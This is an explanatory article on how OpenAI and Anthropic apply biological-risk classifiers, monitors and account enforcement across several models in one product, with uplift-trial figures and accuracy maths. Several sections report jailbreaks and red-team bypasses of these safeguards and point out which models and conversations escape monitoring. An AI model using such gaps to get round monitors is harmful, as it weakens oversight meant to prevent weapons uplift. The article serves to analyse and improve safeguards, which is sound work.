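# Biological-risk safeguards in products with several AI models: attaching them to models or to request content

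## Two ways to decide which requests are checked

Biological-risk safeguards are the measures AI companies use to try to keep their products from helping anyone make or spread a biological weapon. These products are chatbots and programming interfaces that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers to requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both put several models of very different ability into one product, so each has to decide where to apply its safeguards. In a *model-scoped* design, a company attaches them to the models it judges capable enough to be dangerous and protects the rest more lightly. In a *content-scoped* design, it checks requests and answers for hazardous biology whichever model is answering. These labels are descriptive rather than the companies' own, and real products mix the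 two designs.

### Several models in one product

The best models are slow and expensive to run, and most questions do not need them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* estimates that a standard business seat allows 5 to 45 messages every five hours with GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, and 250 to 2,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast one, in the company's tools for coding and longer tasks. A request can reach one model or another by four routes.

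A *router* is a component that automatically selects a model for each request. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a router that chose between a fast model and a slower "thinking" model, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards. An administrator at a company or university could redirect the router to a smaller thinking model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

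Usage limits also move people between models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats switched to a mini version until the limit reset. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI added in March 2026, did not appear in the model menu. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only after using up their allowance of the larger model.

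Users can also choose a model from a menu, from those their subscription allows. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go tiers get GPT-5.6 Luna and cannot select the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last route is a *fallback*, in which a safeguard flags a request and the product passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, does this with many biology requests, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same arrangement for a successor. The user sees a notice, and the menu then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. (OpenAI also uses the word "fallback" for the switch at a usage limit, which has nothing to do with hazardous content.)

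A person who chooses one model can get answers from two or three in an afternoon. If those models have different safeguards, the protection depends on which one answers.

### The layers of safeguard

The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system around it. Only system-level safeguards can move from one model to another.

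Training a model to refuse requests is a safeguard attached to that model, because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The safeguard applies wherever those weights are used, but a company that wants another model to refuse the same requests has to train that one too. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking, the stronger of GPT-5's two main models, to refuse all help with weaponization and to keep its answers general on more ambiguous topics. When specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote prompts to draw out forbidden answers, the model stayed within OpenAI's policy on 92.1% of them, leaving the rest to OpenAI's other safeguards.

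The next safeguard is classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI models that read what the user sends or what the main model writes, and block or redirect what they flag. OpenAI's system for GPT-5 has two stages. First, a *topical classifier*, which is fast and uses little compute, determines whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a slower *reasoning monitor* determines which category of biological hazard the text falls into, if any. Both are separate from the main model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* shows this separation most clearly. The company sells one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 to the public with all its classifiers and Mythos 5 to selected organisations with some of them lifted. Programmes that give vetted users looser safeguards in this way are called *trusted access*.

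Account enforcement targets users rather than individual answers. Automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, and the company can ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police. CBS News reported in September 2026, in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development.

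As summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2*, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) divides safeguards more finely, into capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and safeguards in the wider ecosystem. The choice between attaching safeguards to models and attaching them to request content mainly concerns detection and intervention. Refusal training is necessarily attached to a model, but a company can use a classifier or a review team to check any traffic it carries.

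### Uplift, thresholds and dual-use

Companies rate a model's danger by its *uplift*, the help it gives beyond what a person could get without it. The usual baseline is the internet. A 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, defines uplift for novices as performing better than they would with internet-only resources. By this definition, a model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift, even if the subject is dangerous.

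When a model's rating reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability set in the company's policy, stronger safeguards become compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until sufficient safeguards are in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the research nonprofit METR, lists capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies. OpenAI's threshold is called *High capability*, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's counterpart is *ASL-3* (AI Safety Level 3), a set of deployment and security safeguards that the company first activated for Claude Opus 4.

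Biology is awkward to safeguard because so much of it is *dual-use*, meaning the same knowledge or work serves both legitimate research and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

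OpenAI sorts biological content into three bands. The most serious is help with weaponization, which has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content is assistance that would meaningfully help someone design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, which includes some vaccine and drug research. Low-risk dual-use content is general explanation that would not directly enable laboratory work. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares the three bands to the red, yellow and green of a traffic light.

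### Which traffic, and which words

"What do the safeguards cover?" can mean which traffic they scan or what in the scanned text triggers action, and people often confuse the two. The scanned traffic is the product's *monitored perimeter*, another descriptive label.

GPT-5 shows why the two need separating. OpenAI chose which traffic to check by model, running the two-stage system on all traffic of gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, and the card describes the system as protection for those models. Within that traffic, blocking depended only on content, based on which of the three bands the reasoning monitor assigned to each text. Anyone who heard only that OpenAI scans for hazardous biology might reasonably have assumed that the scanning covered all of ChatGPT.

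Anthropic combines the two approaches differently. Its classifiers run on every request to both Claude Opus 5 and the more capable Opus 5.5, but which requests trigger a fallback depends on the model. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use virology requests, whereas Opus 5 does not fall back to another model for biology requests and keeps safeguards similar to those of an older model. Anthropic writes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that its safeguards "are built to match the capabilities of a model."

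One can test such mixtures by sending the same text to two models in the product. The safeguards are model-scoped to the extent that the classifiers treat the text differently depending on the model, or scan it for only one of them.

### Measuring what a classifier catches

A classifier's *recall* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are true cases. In OpenAI's tests, the topical classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so it missed 4% of the biology conversations, and about a quarter of what it flagged was not biology. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a deliberately difficult set. OpenAI tuned both for recall and accepted that they would sometimes block safe uses.

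Precision on a test set is a poor predictor of precision in daily use, because hazardous requests are rare among real users. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are hazardous, and a classifier that most engineers would call very good catches 96 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be 96 out of about 1,096, or roughly 9%.

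Neither number accounts for traffic that the classifier never sees. For that the useful measure is *coverage*, the share of all hazardous requests that a safeguard both scans and catches:

coverage = (share of hazardous requests inside the monitored perimeter) × (recall on those requests)

If 60% of hazardous requests go to scanned models and the classifier catches 90% of those, it catches 54% of all hazardous requests. A perfect classifier would catch only 60%.

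### One question about vaccines

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT or a product like it how manufacturers make the flu vaccine.

In a model-scoped product, the router will probably send such an easy question to a fast model that the safeguards don't cover, and the person gets an answer without a classifier scanning the question. If the person has picked the strongest model from the menu, the topical classifier flags the same question as biology, the reasoning monitor identifies a general scientific explanation in the low-risk band, and the answer goes through. In a content-scoped product, both checks run whichever model answers.

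If the classifiers are well tuned, the person cannot tell which design the product uses, though the content-scoped product does some extra computing and runs a small risk of a false alarm. The person can tell when the classifiers are badly tuned or very cautious. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and a classifier that broad would very likely have blocked this person's query.

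Suppose the person then asks for detailed laboratory help with growing a live virus for a vaccine. The purpose may be honest, but the request is now in the high-risk dual-use band. A content-scoped product withholds the detail whichever model is answering, provided its monitor catches the request. A model-scoped product does so only if the stronger model is answering. If the fast model is answering, only its training to refuse and the limits of its knowledge can keep the person from getting the detail. How much that matters depends on whether the fast model could give a useful answer.

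### The case for each design

Supporters of the model-scoped design can argue that a model that offers no more than a search engine adds little danger. Scanning its traffic would catch alarming questions but probably prevent little harm. Anthropic says it left biology fallbacks off Opus 5 for this reason, because the model is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Scanning more traffic also costs more and produces more false alarms. If the classifier in the example above scanned another million conversations, all with a model too weak to give uplift, it would produce about 1,000 more false alarms, mostly affecting students and nurses, with no benefit. Homeland Security Newswire adds that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would push legitimate work into less accountable channels.

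All of this assumes that the company has measured each model correctly, and the case for content-scoped coverage begins with doubts about that. When OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability, it said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. But a judgement based on thin evidence can also underrate a model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.1, objects that the rating relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of it. If a company rates a model too low, a model-scoped design leaves that model's traffic unscanned, and the company loses one of the better ways to discover its mistake.

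Account enforcement is another reason to check requests to all the models. OpenAI expects a serious attempt at misuse to involve persistent probing over weeks or months. In a product with several models, someone who does that will leave evidence in conversations with more than one of them, so reviewers who see only the strong model's conversations will miss part of the pattern.

Content-scoped coverage still requires someone to decide where to draw the lines in dual-use biology, and OpenAI concedes that its own lines may sometimes conflict with expert assessments. A model-scoped design requires the same decisions for the models it covers, and it also requires someone to rank the models correctly.

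## Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: two models in one menu under different safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic launched two models together: Claude Opus 4, the stronger one, under ASL-3, and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline for every earlier Claude model. Anyone with access to both could switch between them in the same menu. The launch is an unusually clear case of attaching safeguards to models rather than to request content, and Anthropic published many of the test results behind the decision.

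Sonnet 4 was released under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists that standard's requirements as a usage policy, training to refuse dangerous requests, automated detection of misuse, and channels for reporting flaws. For Opus 4, under ASL-3, Anthropic added real-time classifiers and slower monitors that check conversations afterwards. It also tightened security against theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

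### The tests behind the split

A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy at the time also applied the ASL-3 standard if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Doubt was therefore enough to place Opus 4 under ASL-3, and Anthropic had to be fairly sure that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold to leave it at ASL-2.

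The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial of both models, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Uplift is the score with a model divided by the internet-only score, or about 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. In other tests, the models worked alone on long virology tasks with many steps or answered 33 questions about biological weapons.

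| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift over the internet-only group | 2.53× | 1.70× | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.80 rules it in |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.635 | Same |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Concern above 80% (27 of 33) |

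Opus 4's uplift was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company thought it was too close to the limit to be reassuring, and Opus 4 had exceeded the threshold on one of the virology tasks. The trial was also too small to be precise. The internet-only group averaged 25%, with a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If it had averaged 22%, Opus 4's uplift would have been about 2.9×. Sonnet 4's would have reached 2.8× only if the group had averaged 15%, a much larger error but still within the margin.

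Sonnet 4's virology scores are harder to reconcile with the decision. Both fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme called for additional evaluation. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which seems too strong for a model that scored 0.635 against a threshold of 0.80. The system card makes the weaker claim that the model remained below the thresholds. Participants in the uplift trial also used an earlier, probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, so 1.70× may be an underestimate. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the result.

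Deloitte's biosecurity specialists judged Sonnet 4 more favourably. They found it about as capable as its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, and clearly less capable than Opus 4, which they thought substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers, and every participant in the uplift trial ran into at least one critical failure. Together, the results are good evidence that Opus 4 was the more dangerous model, but weaker evidence that Sonnet 4 was safely below the threshold.

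### Acting on a doubt

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but never concluded that it had. Testing takes longer to give a clear answer as a model gets close to a threshold, so waiting for one would have meant delaying the model's release or selling it with less protection. Anthropic said it might remove the new safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

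Anthropic had partly decided before the results came in. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it chose to put stronger protections on its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that only use would reveal.

Sonnet 4 was only a modest improvement over Sonnet 3.7, which was already on sale under ASL-2, so Anthropic released it without Opus 4's stronger safeguards. Guarding only the new model does little if attackers can get nearly the same help from the old one.

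Small increases in risk can add up unnoticed when each model is compared only to its predecessor. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53× on the same grading scheme, and Sonnet 4 had 1.70×. A few more increases of that size would reach 2.8× without any single release looking alarming. Anthropic declined to treat one of its other biology tests as strong evidence of safety, partly because gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold.

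### What changed for someone who used both

Most people would not have noticed any difference. At launch the Opus 4 classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic aimed them at extended help with making one rather than at single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic had in mind a non-expert attacker who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

When a user sent Opus 4 a hazardous request, a classifier could block the question or cut off the answer. Sonnet 4 relied mainly on its training to refuse, which works well against direct requests. When Anthropic tested tens of thousands of plainly forbidden prompts on many subjects, Sonnet 4 gave a harmless response to 98.99% of them, slightly more than the 98.76% for Opus 4 with its classifiers running.

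It works much less well against people who try hard to get around it. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works on most questions in a field. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), many effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known and worked on most models without this kind of classifier. For models with the classifier, Anthropic expected such a jailbreak to be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days.

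Even if the Opus 4 classifiers had worked perfectly, a determined person could still have got whatever help Sonnet 4 could give. On the trial's figures, the classifiers could reduce the help available from 2.53× to no less than 1.70×. Whether that was enough depends on whether Anthropic was right to consider anything up to 2.8× acceptable. The company itself described written plans as a weak proxy for a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill.

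### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic calls the classifiers on Opus 4 *constitutional classifiers*. The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules describing which kinds of content to allow and which to block. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block content about purifying restricted chemicals. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those in between, which could be legitimate but were relevant to weapons.

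To produce training examples, a language model without refusal training then writes requests that fit each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and reword these examples and add known kinds of jailbreak, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. They then train other language models on the labelled examples to tell the categories apart. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained on too few of them would block far too much harmless content. When a new threat comes up, the company can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

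The original system had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the answer while the main model was writing it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set level, the system stopped the answer there.

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside testers to try to break the ASL-3 classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, a model for which the policy never required them. It could presumably have put them on Sonnet 4 as well, though that would have used more computing power and caused more false alarms.

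### The price of scanning

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the system on jailbreaks that it had not seen in training. It refused over 95% of them with the classifiers, compared with 14% without. But the classifiers had considerable drawbacks in 2025. They raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million requests. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, mostly for conversations that had nothing to do with weapons.

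A safeguard that rarely raises false alarms across all traffic can still raise them often enough on biology questions to be a nuisance to students. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist newly discovered jailbreaks, its false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A year later, classifier safeguards needed much less extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system with two stages. The first is a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the main model produces internally as it writes. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, which reads the request and the answer together.

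| System | Computing, relative to the older system | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence, the first one cheap | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system was also the hardest to break. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Refusals fell less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest by comparing their 0.05% with the 0.38% from January 2025, since their own table shows the older system already at 0.073%. The saving in computing is the bigger change. If the older system added about as much to the computing needed to run a model as the one from January 2025 did, the new one adds a little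 under 1%.

That saving matters most for small models, because a classifier costs about the same per word whatever model it protects, and so adds proportionally more to the cost of running a small one. If a classifier the size of Haiku 4.5 read everything that passed through a model of the same size, checking could cost nearly as much as answering. If it read only 5.5% of the traffic, the extra cost would be closer to a twentieth of the cost of answering. On these rough figures, cost no longer seems to have been a strong reason by 2026 for leaving cheap models without a classifier.

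A probe works on the internal activations of one particular model, and Cunningham and colleagues' production version uses those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company uses probes as part of its safeguard and wants to treat hazardous biology identically in all its models, it has to train a separate probe for each one.

### The line moves with each release

Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4, kept the ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company also ran tests, as it had for Opus 4, to check that the model did not need the next level up. A larger change came in September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. Its mid-range model now had the protection that only its top model had four months earlier, using the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues described.

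Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October under ASL-2. It used a version of Haiku 4.5 to check Sonnet 4.5's conversations for weapons content, but conversations with Haiku 4.5 itself had only the baseline safeguards.

So a model's place in the range is a poor guide to its safeguards. Anthropic introduced the classifiers in one Sonnet after leaving them out of the previous one, and people who stayed on the older version still didn't have them. Anthropic has to repeat the assessment for every release, and it still publishes a separate summary of safety tests and deployment safeguards for each model (Anthropic, 2026).

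### Arguments over a line between models

In mid-2025, few companies had run an uplift trial on which to base such a line. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's trial left real doubt about which side of the line Sonnet 4 fell on, and a company without a trial would have even less evidence for placing its models.

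Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of its scaling policy made the final decision on safeguards, after one internal team tested the models and wrote up the findings and a second team criticised them. Anthropic consulted outside experts, but none had a veto. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from around the time of the launch, scaling policies like Anthropic's were voluntary and the United States had no binding regulation of frontier AI. An outsider who thought the virology scores justified classifiers on Sonnet 4 could only say so in public.

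Anthropic defends narrow safeguards mainly as proportionate. It argued that its policy did not require it to guard against every path to harm, because very restrictive measures could have drawbacks that outweighed their benefits and could distract from other work on reducing risk. Anthropic made this argument about how much to block on Opus 4, but it also applies to Sonnet 4, since people using that model's help had so far produced only plans with critical failures. The company also thought narrow classifiers would attract fewer attacks, since people with legitimate work would rarely run into them and could apply for an exemption if they did.

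The part of that argument about refusals and extra computing was reasonable in 2025 but is much weaker in 2026. With refusals at 0.05% and little extra computing, the classifiers would be worth having even if a company were only slightly unsure about a model, and two scores in the middle zone are more than slight grounds for doubt.

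## GPT-5: monitors on the thinking models, and a router that can choose others

In April 2025, OpenAI put a biological monitor on two models that it had judged to be below its capability threshold. By August it was running a more elaborate monitoring system on some of the models in GPT-5. But a different model answered most GPT-5 questions, and OpenAI did not claim to monitor that model in the same way. Although the company published a lot about how well its monitors worked, it said very little about whether or how it checked the other models' answers.

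### Monitoring two models below the threshold

The two models were o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its system card that neither had reached High capability in biology, but that several tests indicated its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It expected its models to cross that threshold soon. The two models could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which OpenAI considered a limited risk because such experts know so much.

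OpenAI's policy did not require a formal report on the two models' safeguards because neither model reached High. The company still added a reasoning monitor that could block the models' answers. The monitor was similar to one OpenAI already used for image generation in GPT-4o, a fast model that doesn't reason at length.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe during about 1,000 hours of trying to get dangerous biological information out of the models. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four, a recall of 98.7%. But the conversations were already over, so testers could not respond to a block by trying something else. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt.

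OpenAI explained the new safeguards by pointing to the gains in ability that came from reasoning. It attached the monitor to models by type, without waiting for either o3 or o4-mini to reach the threshold, so the monitor covered the small o4-mini as well as o3.

### ChatGPT agent, the first launch treated as High

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long research tasks. It was the first release that the company treated as High capability, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. OpenAI was concerned that small improvements in successive models could add up, the same problem that Anthropic's uplift figures for its Sonnet models had raised two months earlier.

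SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested a version of the agent that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. The agent performed about as well as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, but SecureBio thought the agent's research skills would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

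OpenAI planned its safeguards around two kinds of attacker: a novice trying to make a known biological threat, and an expert using the model to do the same work more easily. The two-stage system, made up of a topical classifier and a reasoning monitor, ran on all the agent's traffic, so it monitored every user of the agent.

OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices. People with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two 60-minute quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with only search engines and similar resources and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on one subject was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on the other subject 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

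OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect and didn't find one, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expected an attacker to need. Even so, OpenAI cited the result as its reason for thinking that people were unlikely to assemble something dangerous from many harmless-looking answers. It gave the same reason in the GPT-5 system card three weeks later, apparently based on the same trial.

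### The models inside GPT-5

GPT-5 is a family of models, each a successor to an older one. OpenAI claimed that its biological monitoring covered 100% of the traffic for three of them.

| Model | Role | Predecessor | Biological monitoring claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model that answers most questions | GPT-4o | None |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Takes over from gpt-5-main at the usage limit | GPT-4o mini | None |
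| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model for harder problems | o3 | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with extra computing for each answer | o3 Pro | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Takes over from gpt-5-thinking at the usage limit | o4-mini | All traffic |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest and fastest reasoning model, for developers | GPT-4.1 nano | None |

OpenAI described the launch as a whole as High, but the only model it named as High was gpt-5-thinking, with or without the extra computing. It put gpt-5-thinking-mini under the same safeguards without making a separate case for it, so the line in this table does not quite match the High threshold. The line also does not simply separate reasoning models from fast ones, because gpt-5-thinking-nano reasons too but falls on the same side as the fast models.

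According to OpenAI, the router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, how complex it was, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request from the user, such as to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when people switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct.

That list does not include hazard. The router may still have sent many of the most worrying requests to gpt-5-thinking, because detailed laboratory questions tend to be hard. The monitor would then have covered them, but only as a side effect of sorting by difficulty. OpenAI did not report how often this happened. The company planned to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into a single model in the near future, so a router would no longer need to choose between them.

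### One request, several routes

Suppose someone asked GPT-5 in August 2025 for detailed laboratory help growing a live virus for a vaccine, the earlier example of high-risk dual-use biology.

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to answer such a request in general terms, and the two-stage system also checked any exchange with that model. The system scanned the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer at every turn of the conversation. If the model gave too much detail, the system could stop the answer before it reached the user.

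OpenAI's account enforcement also covered these conversations. Its reviewers included specialists in biological threats, and the company tried to stop banned users from returning under new accounts. OpenAI described all these safeguards for the mini version of gpt-5-thinking too, so users who reached the usage limit on the main version were still covered.

If the request went to gpt-5-main, much less is certain. OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models with *safe completions*, a method that teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can. Older training taught models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Safe completions suit dual-use biology because a general answer is often harmless when a detailed one would not be. This means gpt-5-main would have had some relevant training, but OpenAI described training only gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini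 on its biological categories.

OpenAI's general safety tests suggest that training prevented unsafe answers less reliably in the fast model, gpt-5-main, than in gpt-5-thinking. When OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with forbidden requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking answered safely 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%. Unsafe answers were therefore about 13 times as common from gpt-5-main. The prompts were not about biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

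OpenAI did not state whether a biological monitor checked gpt-5-main's answers or whether reviewers looked at its conversations for signs of a weapons project. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that look for harmful activity using classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and it does not limit them to particular models. The company had also said in April that it was developing new classifiers to find high-risk biological prompts and support action against accounts. Either kind of system could have covered gpt-5-main in August. But OpenAI specifically claimed complete coverage for three models and could easily have added the others if the claim had been true of them. Most likely, the fast models had general moderation but not the two-stage biological system.

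The same uncertainty applies to gpt-5-main-mini and to gpt-5-thinking-nano, the model for developers. (OpenAI introduced separate measures for developers, including a way to tell their individual users apart.)

A person might get four answers from gpt-5-main and then ask something harder that the router sends to gpt-5-thinking. The monitor would check the fifth exchange, but OpenAI did not specify whether it would also read the first four, or whether one answer from a thinking model was enough to bring the entire conversation to reviewers' attention. If one answer was enough, the account checks covered much more of the fast model's traffic than the list of covered models suggests. Otherwise, a reviewer could see the last question without the earlier ones needed to understand it.

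### What the accuracy figures measure

OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's classifier and monitor for GPT-5 without retesting them, so their recall and precision figures come from that product's launch.

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on a sample of text meant to resemble ordinary traffic. The labels marking each text as biology or not were "synthetic", which presumably means a model assigned them. OpenAI then set the classifier's sensitivity to catch at least 95% of the biology, so the recall of 0.960 partly reflects that target. This recall is also for biology in general, most of which is harmless. The classifier may recognise a plainly dangerous request more easily than the average biology question, and a disguised one less easily.

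The classifier's low precision matters less because the reasoning monitor checks flagged conversations. If the classifier mistakes a conversation about cooking for one about biology, the monitor should let it through. The mistake uses some extra computing, but the user still gets an answer.

The reasoning monitor faced a much harder test. OpenAI filled the test with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, and had experts label each one. The monitor would probably do better on everyday traffic. Recall fell from 98.7% in April to 83.8% in July, but the July test was deliberately more difficult, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI's monitoring got worse.

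A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the monitor adds. On the specialists' prompts mentioned earlier, 7.9% of gpt-5-thinking's answers broke OpenAI's policy. If the two stages caught those answers at the rates in their own tests, and independently of each other, they would stop about 80% of them:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

About 1.5% of the answers would then be unsafe and still reach the user, roughly a fifth of the share without the monitor. The true figure could be lower, because the system checks questions as well as answers and repeats the checks at every turn. It could also be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitor.

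On the same prompts, 17.1% of o3's answers broke the policy, compared with 6.4% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's. The smaller new model did slightly better than the larger one, so companies can train a small model to decline these requests. OpenAI gave no figures for gpt-5-main on these prompts.

It also didn't measure how quickly reviewers would notice a real attacker. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, the company sent two days of its testers' traffic through the enforcement process. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. This result is encouraging, but testers attack constantly because it is their job. Someone who asked a few careful questions a week would be much harder to detect, particularly if some of those questions went to a model whose conversations the reviewers weren't scanning.

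### Outside tests and criticism

OpenAI gave several outside groups early access to both products and published summaries of what they found.

| Testers | Product | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety | ChatGPT agent | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | 3 partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | ChatGPT agent and an earlier system on o3 | 4 rounds | 7 universal attacks |
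| 19 people with doctorates in biology | gpt-5-thinking | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content |
| Gray Swan's public testing platform | gpt-5-thinking | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports (0.98%) |
| FAR.AI | gpt-5-thinking | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities and one possible complete bypass, with much poorer answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | gpt-5-thinking | Not published | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every safeguard |

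OpenAI said it had patched the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent. It said it had also dealt with the 16 submissions above its thresholds, either by changing the product or by deciding after review that its policy allowed the content.

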